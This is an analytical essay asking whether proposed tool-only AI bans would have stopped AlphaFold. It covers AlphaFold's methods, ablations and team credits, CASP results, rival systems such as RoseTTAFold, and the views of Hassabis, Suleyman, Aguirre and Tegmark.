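Tool advocates can also point to the programs themselves. Aguirre names AlphaGo, which persuaded Hassabis to turn to science, among the least problematic kinds of AI. Its successor AlphaZero played board games, and both versions of AlphaFold predicted protein structures. Aguirre also set his cap on computing above the level of any system trained by March 2025, so no system from 2020 or earlier could have reached it.

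MuZero comes closest to being an exception, but Aguirre's scheme allows general-purpose systems unless they are also highly autonomous and highly capable, and MuZero was capable only at games. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably have allowed it too, because the bill's test is whether a system matches people across a broad range of domains, and MuZero played only a few board games and several dozen video games.

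This is the tool side's best factual reply. To answer it, the lab side has to argue from a ban's effect on investors and recruits rather than from the programs themselves, since a permanent ban would have made the first step of DeepMind's pitch illegal.

But Aguirre and Tegmark don't propose a permanent ban. Aguirre leaves open building controllable general AI later. Tegmark compares his pause to the rule that a company can't sell a drug until regulators approve it, and he expects large potential profits to give companies a strong incentive to work out how to control general AI. Drug companies raise money for years to develop products they aren't yet allowed to sell. DeepMind might have done the same by pitching a plan to solve intelligence, prove it safe, and then use it.

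The comparison helps the tool side, but less than it first appears to. A drug company knows roughly which trials it must pass, but nobody knows how to give general AI a safety guarantee like a jet engine's. Tegmark himself thinks anyone is very unlikely to find a way in time if companies keep scaling up as fast as they can. Investors found DeepMind's plan confusing in 2010, even without an approval process that nobody knew how to complete. A conditional ban would still have deterred some of them, though probably fewer than a permanent one.

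### The price of waiting

Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer under a tool-only regime and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if general AI turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. If they rush and lose control, they can't go back. Tegmark likewise thinks safe general AI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for.

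"Almost everyone" is optimistic for a 20-year wait. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die in that time, equal to about one in seven of the people now alive. General AI wouldn't have saved most of them, but a defender of the labs only has to argue that it would have saved a fraction.

As a rough calculation, suppose that general AI, arriving 20 years earlier, would have prevented a third of those deaths, equal to about 5% of the people now alive. Judged only by deaths among people now alive, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered by more than five percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the wait for a much smaller reduction, while someone who thinks the danger negligible would not accept it at all.

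AlphaFold adds very little to either side of this calculation. The estimate of a third covers everything that general AI might do for medicine, and getting one protein predictor a few years sooner is a tiny benefit by comparison. Aguirre's argument would easily still hold if the world lost one discovery like AlphaFold, but it would be harder to defend if the world lost every such discovery for 20 years.

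### Hassabis's preferred order

Hassabis agrees with parts of both positions. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold" (excerpted in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*). *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he wanted to use the extra time to work on problems such as curing cancer. He also said that leading labs had systems similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of faults such as making things up.

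He described his preferred course in more detail in an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, transcribed by Versolexis. The best scientists would have worked on general AI together, in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments share. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken a decade or even two longer, and that the delay would have been reasonable given the stakes.

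People would not have had to wait that long for the benefits. While the slow work went on, researchers would have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold, which he imagined leading to cancer treatments, new materials and new sources of energy. Those systems could have used the general algorithms that the larger project was developing, without being general themselves.

Hassabis blames a technical surprise followed by a commercial one. He and other researchers had expected language to need perhaps one to three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning on top turned out to be enough. OpenAI then scaled up the approach and released ChatGPT, and nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how popular it would become. AI companies have been in a commercial race ever since, and rivalry between the United States and China has added to the pressure. In June 2026 he was still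 describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

He sees some benefits in the race. Progress is faster, the public can use systems only a few months behind the laboratories' best, and society can adjust gradually. Millions of users also find faults that no internal testing would find.

Tool advocates can use much of this. The person who led the company that made AlphaFold thinks that narrow systems could have brought major benefits well before general AI arrived. His extra decade or two is also about as long as Tegmark is willing to wait. The institution is similar too. Aguirre mentions proposals for a "CERN for AI", though he points out that none exists, and the stricter plan he endorses relies on a similar body.

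Hassabis's regret also weakens the rejoinder. Its defenders credit AlphaFold to a lab that was pursuing general AI, but DeepMind built it before the race began. Once several companies were pursuing the same goal, commercial pressure shifted Hassabis's attention to chatbots and other consumer products. If general-AI labs produce systems like AlphaFold mainly when they have few rivals, the record from 2016 to 2020 is a poor guide to what the same labs will do now. A rule that slowed all of them equally might lead to more such systems.

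The lab side can reply that in Hassabis's ideal history, people still build general AI, but more slowly, and produce specialised systems along the way. If work on general algorithms stopped, there might be fewer of these systems. However, Hassabis said only that they might depend on that work, not that they would have been impossible without it.

It is also easy for the head of a company competing to build general AI to say that he would have preferred to go slower. Hassabis doesn't explain how the labs could have agreed to slow down, or what would have stopped the first one to break the agreement. Aguirre and Tegmark would use the law. The closest match to Hassabis's preferred order may therefore be a conditional ban that leaves general AI as a distant goal for a shared international project and lets narrow tools develop freely in the meantime. That would mean giving up the private general-AI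 lab, the institution the rejoinder is meant to defend.

### Suleyman's domain-specific superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, proposed another middle course in November 2025, when he was running Microsoft's AI division. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he argued for systems that exceed human ability but stay within limits people set, and that mostly work on particular problems. His main examples included medical diagnosis and clean energy. He rejected an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

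In Aguirre's terms, Suleyman would make AI as capable as possible while limiting its autonomy and, for the most part, its generality. AlphaFold fits that description almost perfectly. Hassabis treats such systems as benefits gained on the way to general AI, whereas Suleyman treats them as closer to the goal itself. But Suleyman was describing a company's intentions, which the company can revise, and he also wanted an AI companion for everyone, which is hard to imagine as a narrow system.

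His medical example shows how the meaning of "domain-specific" has shifted since AlphaFold. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates general language models that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a patient and ordering tests. AlphaFold used a general-purpose method but was trained on proteins, whereas MAI-DxO runs on models that are themselves general. A tool-only law could therefore permit MAI-DxO but make it unusable by forbidding those models. Aguirre's version would avoid this as long as the models stayed under his cap and took few actions of their own.

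## What general-AI research contributed to AlphaFold

Defenders of general-AI labs credit AlphaFold to methods and people that DeepMind gathered in pursuit of general AI. DeepMind's 2020 and 2021 papers in *Nature* describe the two versions of the system in enough detail to trace most of what went into them. The finished system contains none of the game-playing methods that made the company famous. Its data, its central biological idea and the test used to judge it came from publicly funded science, and its best-known AI component came from Google researchers working on translation. DeepMind designed a new network, which was a large achievement, and chose to attempt the problem when it did.

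### How the project began

In March 2016 a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," Hassabis said, adding that he had thought so before but was now certain. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) traces his interest to 2009, when he was a researcher at MIT and heard about Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington. Players who know no biology score points for folding proteins into plausible shapes, and they have sometimes beaten the best software.

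According to a summary on tianpan.co (2026) of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), AlphaGo's match reminded Hassabis of the protein-folding game Foldit, and he decided that the machinery DeepMind had built for Go was general enough to use on proteins. Hassabis had already called Foldit an inspiration in a BBC report, which a forum thread started by the Foldit player Susume linked to when the AlphaFold 2 results came out.

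Jumper described a second origin in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). He said that a small group at DeepMind spent a hackathon week searching Google for "grand challenges in biology" and found protein folding on the list. The two efforts later merged. Jumper joined only in 2017, so he probably heard this from colleagues, but his account is consistent with the credits in the second *Nature* paper. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) credits Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Richard Evans and Andrew Senior with conceiving the project. If the hackathon story is right, some of AlphaFold's founders came to proteins through a web search, which any group of machine-learning researchers could have done in a free week.

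The team first tried reinforcement learning, which had worked for Go. AlphaGo had improved largely by playing against itself, but protein folding has no opposing player. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn, and there were even more possible folds than Go moves. Jumper later said that both reinforcement learning and an early attempt to find the lowest-energy shape were wrong directions.

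The team then turned to supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with known answers until it can reproduce them. Kahn notes that most business applications of AI use this method. AlphaGo gave Hassabis the confidence to start, but the part of it he first hoped to reuse did not help.

### AlphaFold 1

The first AlphaFold relied on biologists' finding that amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. This happens because a second mutation can sometimes repair the damage that a first would do to the protein's shape. To find these pairs, researchers line up many related sequences, such as versions of the same protein from different species, in what is called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for positions that vary together.

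Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe a two-stage system in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*. In the first stage, a neural network used statistics from the alignment, including 484 numbers for every pair of residues (the amino acids in the chain), to estimate how far apart each pair would end up. It divided the distances from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 bins and gave each bin a probability. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, slightly less than the width of an atom.

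The second stage searched for a shape that agreed with these estimates. The team turned the probabilities into a penalty, which in simplified form is

V = −Σ [log P(d_ij | sequence, alignment) − log P(d_ij | length)]

Here d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in a trial shape, and the sum covers all pairs. The penalty is low when the network gives the trial distances a high probability. The second term corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that length. The team added a term for the angles along the chain and another, from the academic program Rosetta, that stops atoms from overlapping. Gradient descent, a standard procedure, then adjusted the angles in small steps to reduce the total penalty. The team ran it 5,000 times for each protein and kept the shape with the lowest total.

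The first AlphaFold is closer than AlphaFold 2 to Hassabis's general recipe, in which a learned model guides a search. But it searched for structures by gradient descent rather than the tree search AlphaGo used, and the team adopted gradient descent for this only partway through the 2018 CASP contest. Before that, the team used fragment assembly, an older academic method.

Senior and colleagues also ran ablation tests, removing parts of the system to see how much each mattered. They measured accuracy on 377 test proteins with the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1. Without the distance predictions, the score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing the angle term or the Rosetta term made little difference, and a final round of refinement with Rosetta added only 0.007.

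The distance predictions therefore accounted for most of AlphaFold's accuracy. Other groups had mostly predicted only whether two residues would touch. Fine detail in the distances mattered little, since accuracy suffered only when the team merged the 64 distance bins into fewer than six. *How DeepMind Achieved Its Protein Folding Triumph*, an essay on Mallaby's book, exaggerates the value of that detail when it compares the change from predicting contact to predicting distance with going from black-and-white to colour television.

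Pushmeet Kohli told Kahn that predicting distances seemed odd to most molecular biologists but obvious to DeepMind's deep-learning experts, because a network learns more from a distance than from a yes or no about contact. Machine-learning skill clearly improved the biology here, but researchers outside general-AI labs had this skill too. Jinbo Xu, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, independently proposed a similar method and had already pioneered deep learning for predicting contacts.

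Jumper described the rest of the first system as "relatively off-the-shelf neural network technology", according to Tech Brew's *DeepMind’s Neural Network Helped Solve a 50-Year-Old Mystery in Computational Biology* (2020). Training the distance network took about five days on eight graphics processors.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 also begins with an alignment of related sequences, but its network reads the sequences directly instead of receiving statistics about which residues evolved together. "Instead of providing more information, we actually provided less," Jumper told Kahn. DeepMind had made a similar choice years earlier when it gave its Pong program raw pixels, so supporters of general-AI labs could reasonably see the labs' preference for general learning in this design. But academics had tried the idea too, and Jumper and colleagues cite rawMSA, a 2019 system by Claudio Mirabello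 and Björn Wallner that learned from raw alignments.

The network keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues. DeepMind's Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, updates both tables repeatedly. When two columns of the sequence table vary together, the network can record in the pair table that those residues are probably close. The pair table then influences which residues the network compares when it next updates the sequence table. Much of this processing uses attention, the transformer's main operation, in which each item takes in information from the others and the network learns which ones matter most.

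The Evoformer also accounts for geometry. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The network therefore updates its representation of each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to, which helps it predict distances that could exist together in three dimensions.

A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts every piece at the same point, and moves and rotates them into position over several rounds. The chain can break along the way, which lets the module correct one region without moving the rest. The module also places the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation, a step the team calls recycling. The information passes through 192 blocks in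 total. Some proteins reach the right shape within the first few blocks, while one difficult coronavirus protein needed nearly all of them.

Besides training AlphaFold 2 to predict measured protein structures, DeepMind trained it to fill in hidden parts of the sequence alignment, a task adapted from Google's language model BERT.

The team also trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own predictions, a technique adapted from work on image recognition. It used an early version of the system to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, then trained a new version on a mixture in which three-quarters of the examples came from those predictions. This resembles AlphaGo's self-play, but self-play produces reliable new information because the rules of Go determine who won. AlphaFold 2's predictions had no comparable check, and the team used the system's own confidence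 to filter out the weaker ones.

### What the ablations show

Jumper and colleagues tested how much AlphaFold 2 depended on its sequence databases by removing some of them and rerunning it on the proteins from the 2020 CASP contest. Removing BFD, a collection of about 2.2 billion protein sequences, lowered the average GDT score by 0.4 points. Removing MGnify, which contains sequences from environmental microbes, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, because neither was left to make up for the loss of the other.

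These averages combine most proteins, for which accuracy barely changed, with a few that lost more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves only slightly beyond about 100. So for some proteins, AlphaFold 2 would have been far worse without databases that biologists had built for other purposes.

Removing parts of the network also reduced accuracy, and no single component explained the system's success. AlphaFold 2 has two ways of updating the triangles. Either one alone still gave highly accurate structures, but using both was more accurate. Recycling improved accuracy markedly and added little training time. Training on the system's own predictions also improved accuracy considerably, although training on measured structures alone still gave high accuracy. A final adjustment using a conventional physics model removed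 some impossible bond arrangements but did not make the predictions more accurate overall.

This looks like the work of a team that made many good decisions rather than finding one decisive trick. According to TBPN Digest, an outside group later trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the available data and found that it still beat the original AlphaFold trained on all of it. Every research group could also use the same measured structures, so the network's design accounts for much of the improvement.

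That is the best technical evidence in the lab's favour, but it is evidence of excellent machine-learning research aimed at proteins. The triangle updates and the structure module solve problems of three-dimensional geometry, and DeepMind did not take them from a general system.

### Who built it

Several people moved between the game projects and AlphaFold. The table compares their earlier work with the credits in the two *Nature* papers. AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

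| Person | Game work | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | Led AlphaGo | Advice | Technical advice and ideas |
| Laurent Sifre | AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Helped design and build it | Thanked, but not an author |
| Karen Simonyan | AlphaZero | Helped design and build it | Thanked, but not an author |
| Oriol Vinyals | Worked on AlphaStar | Thanked, but not an author | Helped develop the network and its training |
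| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Led much of the reinforcement-learning research | Advice and management | Helped conceive and manage it, and gave advice |
| Demis Hassabis | Directed the company | Advice and management | Led the research with Jumper |

AlphaFold didn't use game-playing methods, but researchers from DeepMind's game-playing projects worked on it. Sifre and Simonyan helped build AlphaFold 1, and Sifre was one of five researchers who shared the main credit for it. Among the game researchers, Vinyals made the main hands-on contribution to AlphaFold 2, as one of 13 people credited with developing the network and its training. He may have brought directly relevant experience from AlphaStar, which used attention to keep track of many units at once, but the credits don't specify which parts of AlphaFold 2 he worked on.

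Hassabis told Kahn that DeepMind likes to "start with generalists". About half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers began the project, and the team eventually grew to about 20. It also needed people who knew proteins, such as Jumper. Before his doctorate at the University of Chicago, he had worked on protein simulation, the approach AlphaFold would abandon, at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York. His thesis was on speeding up these simulations, but a single prediction still took roughly a week, according to the Association of Marshall Scholars.

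Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper* credits the improvement in accuracy over AlphaFold's first version to a recent PhD graduate, evidently Jumper. The 2021 paper gives his colleagues more credit, stating that Jumper, Evans and Senior together conceived the idea of a single network that goes from sequence to structure.

Other specialists were important too. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who has a doctorate in computational biology from Oxford, built the protein sets on which the team tested AlphaFold 2. David Jones of University College London advised on structure prediction for the first version. Martin Steinegger, then at Seoul National University, created the BFD database and was the 2021 paper's only author from outside DeepMind. South Korean public grants supported his work.

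Jumper's account of why he applied to DeepMind somewhat weakens the argument from talent. "I had heard this rumor that DeepMind was interested in protein problems," he told Kahn. Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2, came at least partly to work on proteins, so a well-funded protein laboratory might have attracted him too. The pursuit of general AI may still explain why so many strong machine-learning researchers were already at DeepMind when he arrived.

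### Where the methods and data came from

The eight Google researchers behind the transformer wanted to improve machine translation. They came mainly from Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind and had not been founded to build general AI. A former DeepMind researcher quoted by tianpan.co said that colleagues "got in trouble" for writing a paper with Brain. Google published the transformer openly, so DeepMind had no special access to the idea.

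The rest of the AI toolkit has a similar history. AlphaFold 1 used a type of network that Microsoft researchers had developed to recognise images, and AlphaFold 2 ran on Google's chips and software. DeepMind's earlier work did contribute some tools. Senior and colleagues cite WaveNet, the company's 2016 speech generator, for the layers in their network, and both teams used Sonnet, DeepMind's programming library. Both tools were useful, but AlphaFold would probably have been possible without them.

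This history supports only the broader form of the argument from methods, which is a case for large-scale research on general-purpose methods, whatever the reason for doing it.

AlphaFold's largest input was probably the Protein Data Bank. Kahn cites an estimate of $120,000 and a year's work to determine one structure by X-ray crystallography. At that price, replacing the roughly 170,000 structures then in the archive would cost about $20 billion. This figure is rough because costs vary widely between proteins and have changed over the decades. Training AlphaFold 2 cost under $1 million, according to tianpan.co, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's processor cores.

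Biologists also supplied the idea of using evolutionary evidence. Senior and colleagues cite a 1987 study of correlated mutations in viruses related to tobacco mosaic virus, published more than two decades before DeepMind existed. Academic groups developed the programs that searched for and aligned related sequences. CASP, funded through the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, gave the team a clear target and a test it couldn't adjust in its own favour. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis thanked the CASP community and experimental biologists alongside the AlphaGo and AlphaZero teams.

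### Management and ambition

DeepMind contributed more than methods. After AlphaFold 1 won in 2018, one team member reportedly wanted to declare victory and move on. Hassabis refused. For the next three months, the team's results did not improve, and the team began to panic.

Hassabis told Kahn that he manages such projects by switching between two modes. In "strike mode" he pushes a team to get everything it can from an existing system. When progress slows, he switches to "creative mode", in which researchers try unusual ideas and he accepts that results may get worse for a while. According to tianpan.co, he also judges whether a stuck team has a future by how freely it produces ideas, and this "fluency test" was decisive at one point in AlphaFold's development.

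DeepMind was also careful to check its own results. In November 2019, Tunyasuvunakool saw AlphaFold 2 predict many newly released structures to within about 1.5 ångströms. She assumed she had accidentally tested it on proteins from its training data. The team spent several days looking for the mistake and found none.

These habits plausibly helped, but the evidence that they were decisive is weak. Nearly all of it comes from people who worked on the project and were explaining its success. There is also no comparable team that worked on the same problem under different management. DeepMind's management did not guarantee success elsewhere. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis assembled roughly 20 researchers, about as many as worked on AlphaFold, to beat the financial markets, and the project never earned any revenue. The comparison isn't fair, because Google had not approved the project and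 DeepMind disbanded it, but it is a reminder that people study the methods of successful teams more often than those of unsuccessful ones.

It is also unclear how much of this depended on general AI. Hassabis developed the fluency test after his video-game company, Elixir Studios, failed. The evidence that ambition mattered is somewhat better, because Hassabis described what he believed in the conversation filmed in Seoul, before anyone knew whether the project would work. But another organisation could have attempted the project for a different reason.

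### What each kind of ban would have removed

The table shows how the three versions of a tool-only regime would have affected each input if the rules had been in force from 2010. The Sanders–Casar bill would have had much the same effect on these inputs as Aguirre's rules.

| Input | Origin | Did general-AI research supply it? | Aguirre's ban and computing cap | Ban on superintelligence only | Ban on pursuing general AI |
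|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured protein structures | Publicly funded laboratories | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sequence databases and alignment programs | Mostly academic and public bodies | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Use of co-evolving residues | Academic biology | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| CASP | Academic organisers with US public funding | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Transformer and image-recognition networks | Google and Microsoft | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
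| Chips and main software | Google | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Self-play and tree search | DeepMind's games research | Yes, but AlphaFold 2 didn't use them | Kept | Kept | Lost at DeepMind, with no direct effect on AlphaFold 2 |
| Evoformer and structure module | The AlphaFold team | Partly: a general-AI lab paid for them, but the team designed them for proteins | Kept, unless the ban deterred DeepMind's investors or staff | Probably kept | Lost, unless the same people or others had built them elsewhere |
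| Decision to start in 2016 and persist | Hassabis and colleagues | Plausibly, through the success at Go | Kept, with the same risk | Probably kept | Probably lost or delayed |

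## Whether AlphaFold would have appeared without a general-AI lab

If DeepMind had never worked on proteins, another group would very probably have matched AlphaFold 2 eventually, because dozens were already trying to predict protein structures from the same public data. The relevant question is how long that would have taken. CASP tested DeepMind and its rivals on the same proteins, so its records show how far ahead the company was and how fast everyone else was improving.

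### Scores before and after DeepMind arrived

To calculate a GDT score, assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and compare the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores about 84.

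A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. In their overview of the 2018 contest, the organisers reported that predictions scoring above about 50 usually have the right overall fold, and those above about 75 also get many atomic details right (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). DeepMind (2020) reported Moult's informal view that a score of about 90 is competitive with laboratory measurement.

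The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, so predictors can't start from a similar shape. The table shows the best group's median score in that category and how often the best predictions of which residues touch were right.

| Contest | Best median GDT, free modelling | Correct contact predictions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Flat for about ten years | About 20% | Very little |
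| 2014 | Slightly higher | Slightly more than 20% | Better statistics for finding residues that evolve together |
| 2016 | About 40 | 47% | Wider and more successful use of those statistics |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) | About 70% | Deep learning |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) | No further improvement | AlphaFold 2's new design |

The median scores come from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). The account of the earlier contests comes from *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (Mohammed AlQuraishi, 2018). AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, wrote the 2018 account just after his own system lost in that year's contest.

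The field was speeding up before DeepMind joined it. AlQuraishi judged the improvement from 2014 to 2016 to be about as large as the one AlphaFold brought in 2018, though it received little press coverage. Several groups also reached similar accuracy in predicting contacts in 2018, and the average of the six best predictions for each protein rose sharply. DeepMind therefore entered just as the problem was becoming tractable, which makes its 2018 result less surprising than it seemed to outsiders.

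### The lead in 2018 and in 2020

AlphaFold was clearly the best system in 2018, but other groups were not far behind. Senior and colleagues counted 43 protein sections for which there was no close template. AlphaFold predicted 24 of them with high accuracy, and the next-best method predicted 14. The assessors also gave each group a z-score for every protein, which measures how far its prediction was above the average. In free modelling, AlphaFold's scores added up to 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. On proteins that did have templates, AlphaFold came fourth when assessors counted only each group's first-choice prediction.

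In 2020, AlphaFold 2's summed z-score was 244.0 and the next group's was 90.8, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. The winner's score was about 2.7 times the runner-up's, up from about 1.4 times in the earlier contest, although the totals aren't directly comparable because the two contests used different proteins and scoring rules. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) reported in their overview of the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, that another group got a higher GDT on only four of the 96 targets.

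According to the same overview, several groups had passed the first AlphaFold's 2018 level by 2020, and automatic servers, some open to the public, performed about as well as it had. Rivals had to rebuild much of the system themselves, because DeepMind had released no code and published the full method only many months after the contest. Even so, DeepMind's 2018 lead lasted about two years or less.

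Other groups had not similarly caught up with AlphaFold 2 when DeepMind revealed it. For some proteins, the next-best method produced nonsense, with a GDT of about 20, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90.

### Ideas that other groups already had

In 2016 and 2017, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago published pioneering work on using deep learning to predict contacts. Xu posted his own paper on predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, and some people in the field expected him to win.

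Yang Zhang's group, which came second in 2018, still predicted only contacts but had sophisticated software for turning them into a folded chain. Xu had better predictions and simpler folding software. AlQuraishi, an informed competitor, thought that combining the two approaches might have rivalled AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind the field might have had to wait for the 2020 contest to see such a combination. He thus put the likely delay for the first AlphaFold at about two years.

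Other groups were working on several of AlphaFold 2's main ideas. AlQuraishi had built a single trainable network that predicted three-dimensional structure from sequence, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another. Several mathematicians and computer scientists were developing networks that recognise a shape however it is turned in space. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years applying such networks to proteins, but the amount of computing the networks needed had slowed the work.

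But nobody outside DeepMind had combined these ideas into a system that came close to experimental accuracy. AlQuraishi's system performed poorly in 2018. Its raw predictions twisted the protein chain around its bonds at physically impossible angles, so CASP's software rejected them, and he had to run them through an older program before he could enter.

AlQuraishi also did not expect anyone to do so soon. In 2018 he wrote that typical scores might reach about 85 in four years if progress continued at AlphaFold's new pace, and warned that it might not. He recalled in a second essay (AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*) that he had not expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s. In 2020, the second-placed group scored roughly what he had expected of the field. His forecast is better evidence than the winning team's memories because he wrote much of it down beforehand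 and had no reason to flatter DeepMind.

### What the imitations show

Other teams have since built many systems like AlphaFold. The table lists the main ones and the information their makers could use.

| System | Date | Main developer | What was already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | Early 2020 | David Baker's group and collaborators | DeepMind's talks on the first AlphaFold |
| RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | David Baker's group | DeepMind's talk on AlphaFold 2 |
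| OpenFold | 2022 | A consortium including AlQuraishi's laboratory | AlphaFold 2's paper and code |
| ESMFold | 2022 | Meta | AlphaFold 2's paper and code |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | AlphaFold 3's paper, but not its code |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Researchers at MIT | AlphaFold 3's paper, with the code released that month |
| Protenix | Around the start of 2025 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | AlphaFold 3's paper and code |

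trRosetta was very similar to the first AlphaFold, and academics soon used it to design new proteins. RoseTTAFold is the more important case because it came so close to AlphaFold 2. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, described it less than eight months after the 2020 contest. Its network works on the sequence, the distances between residues and the three-dimensional coordinates at the same time, and passes information between them.

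The CASP organisers called RoseTTAFold's accuracy "similar" to AlphaFold 2's, but a later review, *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins*, found AlphaFold 2 more accurate. Baker's group had to write RoseTTAFold itself, since the papers describing the two systems came out on the same day, 15 July 2021. The review therefore can't be right that RoseTTAFold is a modified version of AlphaFold 2's code.

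The RoseTTAFold team did know a good deal about what to build, though. DeepMind's talk at the 2020 conference left out most of the detail, and AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk", but he could still pick out the main ideas, including the use of attention on raw alignments. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, describes RoseTTAFold as inspired by AlphaFold but distinct in design.

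A team that copies a result also knows that the result is possible. AlQuraishi explained why this matters by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. Experts know what an engineering problem requires, even if the work is enormous, but nobody knows the route to solving a scientific problem, which may take a year or a century. Once DeepMind had shown that a network could predict structures this accurately, a laboratory could spend a year on the same approach without worrying that it was hopeless. RoseTTAFold therefore shows that an academic group had the skill to build such a system by 2021, but not that the group would have found the approach by then on its own.

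OpenFold and ESMFold are weaker evidence still, since both came after DeepMind had published its paper and code. OpenFold's developers set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2 in a form that others could retrain. Meta changed the method for ESMFold, replacing the alignment of related sequences with a language model trained on proteins. This made ESMFold up to about 60 times faster on short sequences, though less accurate. Meta used it to predict the structures of 617 million proteins from microbes.

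AlphaFold 3 gives a somewhat better test. DeepMind published it in May 2024 with a website where researchers could try it, but didn't release the code until November. Chai Discovery released a comparable system after four months, so it had no official code to adapt. The MIT team released Boltz-1 so soon after DeepMind's code appeared that the team must have done most of the work without that code. Boltz-1 is especially useful evidence because it came from a university, not from a company like ByteDance that also develops large general-purpose models.

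The teams that quickly copied AlphaFold 3 did not discover its method independently. The AlphaFold 3 paper explained it in detail, and everyone could build on AlphaFold 2. By 2024 the field also had more money and more machine-learning researchers, partly because of DeepMind's success. The copies show that other organisations can maintain and extend a system like AlphaFold once a general-AI lab has made it, but they are much weaker evidence of who could have made the first one in 2020.

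### Why universities and drug companies fell behind

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result "a serious indictment of academic science". He estimated that DeepMind had about ten people on the project, against perhaps a few hundred researchers in dozens of academic groups. The organisers similarly wrote in 2021 that the other entrants together probably had far more staff and computing power than DeepMind, but had split them among competing teams.

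AlQuraishi blamed some of this on CASP. Groups kept their discoveries secret until each contest was over, so ideas moved between them only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share results with each other all the time. Universities also employed almost no well-paid software engineers, and he thought much of AlphaFold's success came from engineering that let the team train large models and try many designs quickly. He attributed about half of the 2018 improvement to simple new ideas and half to the engineering of the network.

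AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. They had far more to gain from protein structures than Google's parent company did, and for some families of proteins their private collections of structures rivalled the Protein Data Bank. Yet they had spent almost nothing on new prediction methods. He said their research focused too narrowly on individual drugs, which had driven away the best machine-learning researchers.

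By 2020 he put more weight on people. He wrote that the members of the AlphaFold 2 team were not interchangeable, and that even another group within DeepMind would probably have had a different result. He thought the next most important factor was how the company organised its work. Experienced professionals worked on one problem for years with little administration, while university laboratories constantly lose trained students and have to teach new ones. Eighteen people shared first authorship of the team's conference abstract. Few university researchers would accept that arrangement, because academic careers depend on individual credit.

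None of these advantages requires aiming for general AI. A government or foundation could hire a team of experienced scientists and engineers, give them one problem and let them share the credit. AlQuraishi suggested this approach for other urgent problems, possibly including climate science, and the CASP organisers wanted funders to reconsider their preference for small projects.

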